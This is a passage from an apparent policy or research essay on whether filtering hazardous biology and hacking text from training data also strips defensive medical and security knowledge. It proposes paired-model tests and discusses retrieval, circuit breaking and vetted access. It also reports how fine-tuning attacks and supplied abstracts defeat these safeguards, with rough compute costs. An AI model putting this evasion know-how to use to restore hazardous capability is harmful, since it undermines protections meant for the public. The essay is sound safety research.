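The team checked for damage to harmless biology with high-school and college questions from MMLU. They left out virology and medical genetics, which overlap heavily with the hazard benchmark, both here and in their 53-subject set for other general knowledge. This makes sense for testing whether the damage spread beyond the target, since a drop in virology could mean that the filter was working. But virology questions would also test a doctor's knowledge of dangerous infections, so the tests of harmless knowledge, like Chen and colleagues'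 science tests, didn't cover the area most likely to suffer.

The general set of 53 subjects still included four of the six MMLU subjects that Rathi and Radford count as medicine (anatomy, clinical knowledge, college medicine and professional medicine), but their scores were averaged with those of subjects such as law and philosophy. If every subject counted equally, a 20-point drop in the clinical knowledge score would lower the average by less than 0.4 points. Because the models are public, other researchers could score these subjects separately without training anything.

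### A better test of defensive ability

A defensive test should compare two models that differ only in whether their training data was filtered, as the *Deep Ignorance* models do. The questions should come from the documents the filter removed. Experts could use the protective passages found in an audit to write questions about detection, diagnosis, treatment and decontamination. Some questions should describe a patient's symptoms without naming the hazard, because a doctor often won't know what the patient was exposed to.

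Before running the comparison, the developer should check that the unfiltered model can answer a reasonable share of the questions. If its score is already at chance, filtering can't lower it. In early experiments, Rathi and Radford found that even their largest models did badly on medical tests after training on ordinary web text, so they switched to an educational web corpus to get a usable baseline.

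Tests should have the model answer in its own words, because a wrong answer about treatment can be more harmful than no answer. In Rathi and Radford's appendix, the document-filtered model was asked how to tell a cold from Covid and replied that a cold occurs when the temperature is below 4°C, which most people would recognise as nonsense. When asked how adults get botulism, it gave a fluent answer about contaminated food that a worried reader might well believe, but it wrongly claimed that toxins from fungi can cause the illness.

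A language model graded each answer for relevance, coherence and correctness. That is reasonable for common health questions, but clinicians should grade answers about antidotes, without knowing which model wrote them. They should record dangerous errors separately from omissions. Security analysts could do the same for answers about attacks, although some of that grading can be automatic, such as testing whether a detection rule written by the model catches a recorded attack.

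Asking both models the same questions also makes the comparison more precise. Let *b* be the number of questions that only the unfiltered model gets right, *c* the number that only the filtered model gets right, and *n* the total. The difference in accuracy is (*b* − *c*)/*n*, with a 95% margin of error of about

1.96 × √(*b* + *c* − (*b* − *c*)²/*n*) / *n*.

Suppose both models answer the same 400 questions, and the unfiltered model gets 70% right and the filtered one 64%. If only the unfiltered model is right on 44 questions and only the filtered model is right on 20, the six-point loss has a margin of 3.9 points, so it is probably real. If each model answered a different set of 400 questions, the margin would be 6.5 points, too wide to rule out chance. Neither margin accounts for differences between training runs, so a developer who can afford it should train each model more than once.

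If that is too expensive, a control subject can help to show whether the filtered model is simply a bit worse overall. It should be about as difficult as the main subject but unrelated to the filtered hazards. Heart disease would be a reasonable choice. The developer should also repeat every question with a relevant document in the prompt. The results, invented here, might look like this:

| Questions | Unfiltered | Filtered | Unfiltered, with document | Filtered, with document |
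|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detecting and treating the filtered hazards | 70% | 55% | 88% | 86% |
| Heart disease | 72% | 70% | 89% | 88% |

Without documents, the filtered model scores 15 points lower on the hazards and two points lower on heart disease, so about 13 points of the loss are specific to the filtered subject. With documents, that loss shrinks to one point, which shows that the model lacks facts but can use them when they are supplied. If the loss had stayed at ten points or more with documents, the model would probably also lack the background needed to understand them.

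Existing tests can supply part of this. The US medical licensing questions that Rathi and Radford used cover a wide range of medicine, so they suit the control better than the main test. The virology questions in MMLU are a quick first check for a biology filter. For threat analysis, a developer could ask the model to identify an attacker's techniques from a threat report, as Kassianik and colleagues did with Cisco's model. A developer should still write new questions on the hazards in the forget set, because a model can do well on common infections even if filtering removed everything it would have learned about a rare one.

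### What Kimi K3.1 Pro's hacking scores show

Moonshot came close to this kind of comparison in October 2026. According to Reuters' *Moonshot Curbs Hacking Ability In New Kimi Model As Fears Grow* (2026), the company announced limits on hacking ability as it introduced Kimi K3.1 Pro. It also trained a version without the cuts and compared the two on its own test of exploiting real software flaws. Constantin gives the scores, along with those of two other open-weight models:

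| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3 (the previous model) | 33.3% |
| K3.1 Pro, trained without the cuts | 90.5% |
| K3.1 Pro, as released | 81% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash (a rival model) | 85.7% |

The cuts doubled the share of tasks the model failed, from 9.5% to 19%, but removed only about a sixth of its improvement over K3. Moonshot's stated aim was to avoid pushing the limits of what freely available models can do. The released model scored below DeepSeek's but was still far more capable than its predecessor. Much of the improvement probably came from better general programming ability, which deleting material about attacks wouldn't remove.

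These results shouldn't count as evidence against pretraining filters. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* confirms that the model is a post-trained version of Kimi K3, so its base model had already learned whatever K3's pretraining corpus contained about attacks.

Maier praises the company for frankly describing how it measured and reduced the model's ability to write exploits. But a defender can't learn from an exploit test whether this reduction also made the model worse at explaining an attack or fixing the flaw behind it. The skills overlap, since a person has to understand a flaw to exploit or repair it.

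The released model scored 65.7% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of coding agents, less than a point behind Claude Opus 5.5. It evidently still codes well, but we would need the unfiltered version's score to tell how much the filtering weakened it. Moonshot trained both versions, so it could test them on a set of defensive tasks at little extra expense. If the unfiltered model wrote noticeably better detection rules, the company could search the removed documents for defensive material.

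### Supplying documents when the model needs them

The simplest way to restore missing knowledge is to put a relevant document in the prompt. A hospital could connect a filtered model to a library of treatment guidelines. For each question, software would search the library and add what it found to the prompt. The hospital wouldn't have to retrain the model, and it could update a guideline the day it changes.

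To test how well filtered models use such documents, O'Brien and colleagues had Claude 3.7 Sonnet write 1,000 multiple-choice questions from the abstracts of papers in the WMDP biology forget set. They intended the questions to be difficult for a non-expert without the abstract and trivial with it. Both filtered and unfiltered models did well when the abstract was in the prompt.

This is a weakness against attackers, but it is encouraging for restoring what the filtered model lacks. The test doesn't directly measure protective use, because the instructions told Claude to write about creating biological threats and to avoid biodefence. Still, a model that can read an unfamiliar abstract about a dangerous virus can probably read one about its treatment.

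Helping a real doctor is harder than this test. Each abstract contained the answer, so the models didn't have to search for it or combine several sources. A doctor with an unexplained case might also describe only the symptoms, and a model that has never learned about the poison may not know what to look up. A developer should therefore test the whole system, including the search, on questions that don't name the hazard.

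Circuit breaking, another safeguard, could also interfere with defensive work. It trains a model to scramble its internal processing of harmful examples. When the team tried it, it stopped models from answering the hazard questions even when they were given the abstract. This helps against an attacker who has hazardous papers, but it might also stop a doctor's model from using a treatment guideline on the same virus. Anyone who combines filtering with circuit breaking should rerun the defensive test afterwards.

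For an open-weight model, the benefit of circuit breaking may not justify this risk. None of the models the team tested withstood an attacker who both fine-tuned them and supplied the abstracts.

The library needs the same careful filtering as the training corpus. If it contains the full Agent A review, the model can retrieve the 600 production tokens for anyone who asks. A library is much smaller than a corpus, so experts could cut that section by hand and keep the remaining 9,400 tokens. A developer could publish the edited library with an open-weight model, and users without reliable internet could keep a copy.

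### Training the text back in

Some knowledge is more useful in the model's weights than in a library. For example, a model that has learned the early signs of poisoning can recognise them in a long conversation that nobody thought was about poison. To restore abilities like this, the developer has to train the model on some of what the filter removed.

Rathi and Radford suggest that a developer could restore what the filtered model lacks fairly efficiently, without retraining from scratch, while an attacker would still need considerable resources to do so. They base this on their finding that loss masking works much less well when it starts late in training, and conclude that most of the benefit of filtering comes early.

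This experiment is weak support for restoration because the order is reversed. Its models were trained on medical text first and had it masked later, whereas a restored model would be trained on filtered text first and the missing text later. The experiment shows that early exposure leaves lasting knowledge, but not that late exposure can replace it. It could even suggest that early text is especially valuable.

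Their fine-tuning attacks are more relevant because they restored the models' ability to predict the text of medical papers. Larger models needed less of this training as a share of their pretraining computation. But a model that predicts medical papers well may still answer a patient's question incorrectly, so a developer would also have to run the open-ended test.

The attacks by O'Brien and colleagues give a rough idea of how much compute it takes to restore filtered knowledge. Pretraining one of their models took about 15,600 GPU-hours. Training it for two passes over the 24,453 forget papers took about 17 hours on two GPUs, or roughly 0.2% as many GPU-hours, and still didn't fully restore the hazardous knowledge. Protective knowledge that the same filter removed may be just as slow to restore, so a developer should plan for a longer run than a quick fine-tune and mix in general text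 so that the model keeps its other abilities.

Access to the right text gives the developer a big advantage over an attacker. O'Brien and colleagues argue that good data may be a bigger obstacle for attackers than computation, and note that creating the WMDP datasets and tests cost over $200,000. A developer who saved the removed documents already has the material. But the saved text also includes production content, so putting it all back would undo the filter.

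It would be better to restore only the knowledge that the defensive test shows is missing. If a model has lost the treatment for three hazards, the developer needs to clean only the documents about those three. That might be a few thousand documents instead of several million, which makes careful methods practical. A strong language model could mark the passages about production, and experts could check them before the text goes into a final stage of training.

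Afterwards, the developer should retest hazardous knowledge as well as protective knowledge. Some evidence suggests that ordinary further training won't bring hazardous knowledge back. When O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned their filtered models on Wikipedia text, scores on hazardous biology didn't improve, while models protected only by circuit breaking quickly lost that protection. But treatment text about a dangerous virus is much closer to the forget set than a random Wikipedia article is, so training on it could have a larger effect.

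### Vetted access and who loses from filtering

Some text will remain too hazardous to restore for everyone, even though certain researchers and defenders need it. For closed models, O'Brien and colleagues suggest keeping it in databases that the model can search only for trusted users. This has practical advantages over giving those users a separate model. The provider can log every search and withdraw a person's access immediately, and a single leaked document does less damage than leaked weights.

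A separate model may be worth the extra risk for users who need more than facts. A laboratory designing a new antidote needs a model that can reason about how an agent works, which may require knowledge in the weights. The developer could continue training the filtered base model on the removed text and offer the result only to registered users. Models with removable modules would serve the same purpose without a second training run, if that method proves practical for large models.

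How much of this is necessary depends on how precise filtering can be, and people who work on safeguards disagree about that. Sceptics argue that removing only text about weapons has little effect on what a model can do, because much of the relevant ability comes from ordinary chemistry and biology. They say a filter broad enough to make a difference would make the model much less useful to scientists. They also expect filtering to matter less as models get better at doing their own research, and they prefer classifiers that check a model's inputs and outputs.

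Supporters of filtering reply that there is too little public evidence for such a firm conclusion. They say a disappointing result might come from a crude filter, or from failing to replace the removed text with harmless text on related subjects. They point to *Deep Ignorance*, where a simple filter brought scores on hazardous knowledge close to chance in one question format without notably lowering scores in high-school and college biology.

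That result shows that a filter can leave a model's knowledge of college biology intact. It can't settle this dispute, which is mostly about more advanced knowledge. The benchmark also left out virology, and the models were far smaller than the ones the sceptics have in mind. Scoring pairs of larger models on virology, toxicology and realistic research tasks would be more informative than further tests of textbook biology.

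Supporters also argue that most people would lose very little from filtering. If advanced dual-use knowledge mainly helps a small number of scientists, while most of the risk of misuse comes from the general public, nearly everyone could use the filtered model and the scientists could register for the full one.

This is convincing for specialised research, but less so for mixed documents. The people who need the protective content in a toxicology review include nurses, ambulance crews and parents whose child has swallowed something. Most of them will never register in advance, and they may need an answer within minutes. Small companies facing a cyberattack have a similar problem if they have no security team to apply for access.

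For this reason, developers should restore clear treatment and detection text for everyone and use vetting only for production content and for facts that serve both purposes. Vetting also works only while the provider controls the fuller model. If an open-weight developer published a fuller version for trusted users, anyone could copy it. Those users would need a hosted service instead, which may not help a hospital that chose an open-weight model to keep patient data on site.
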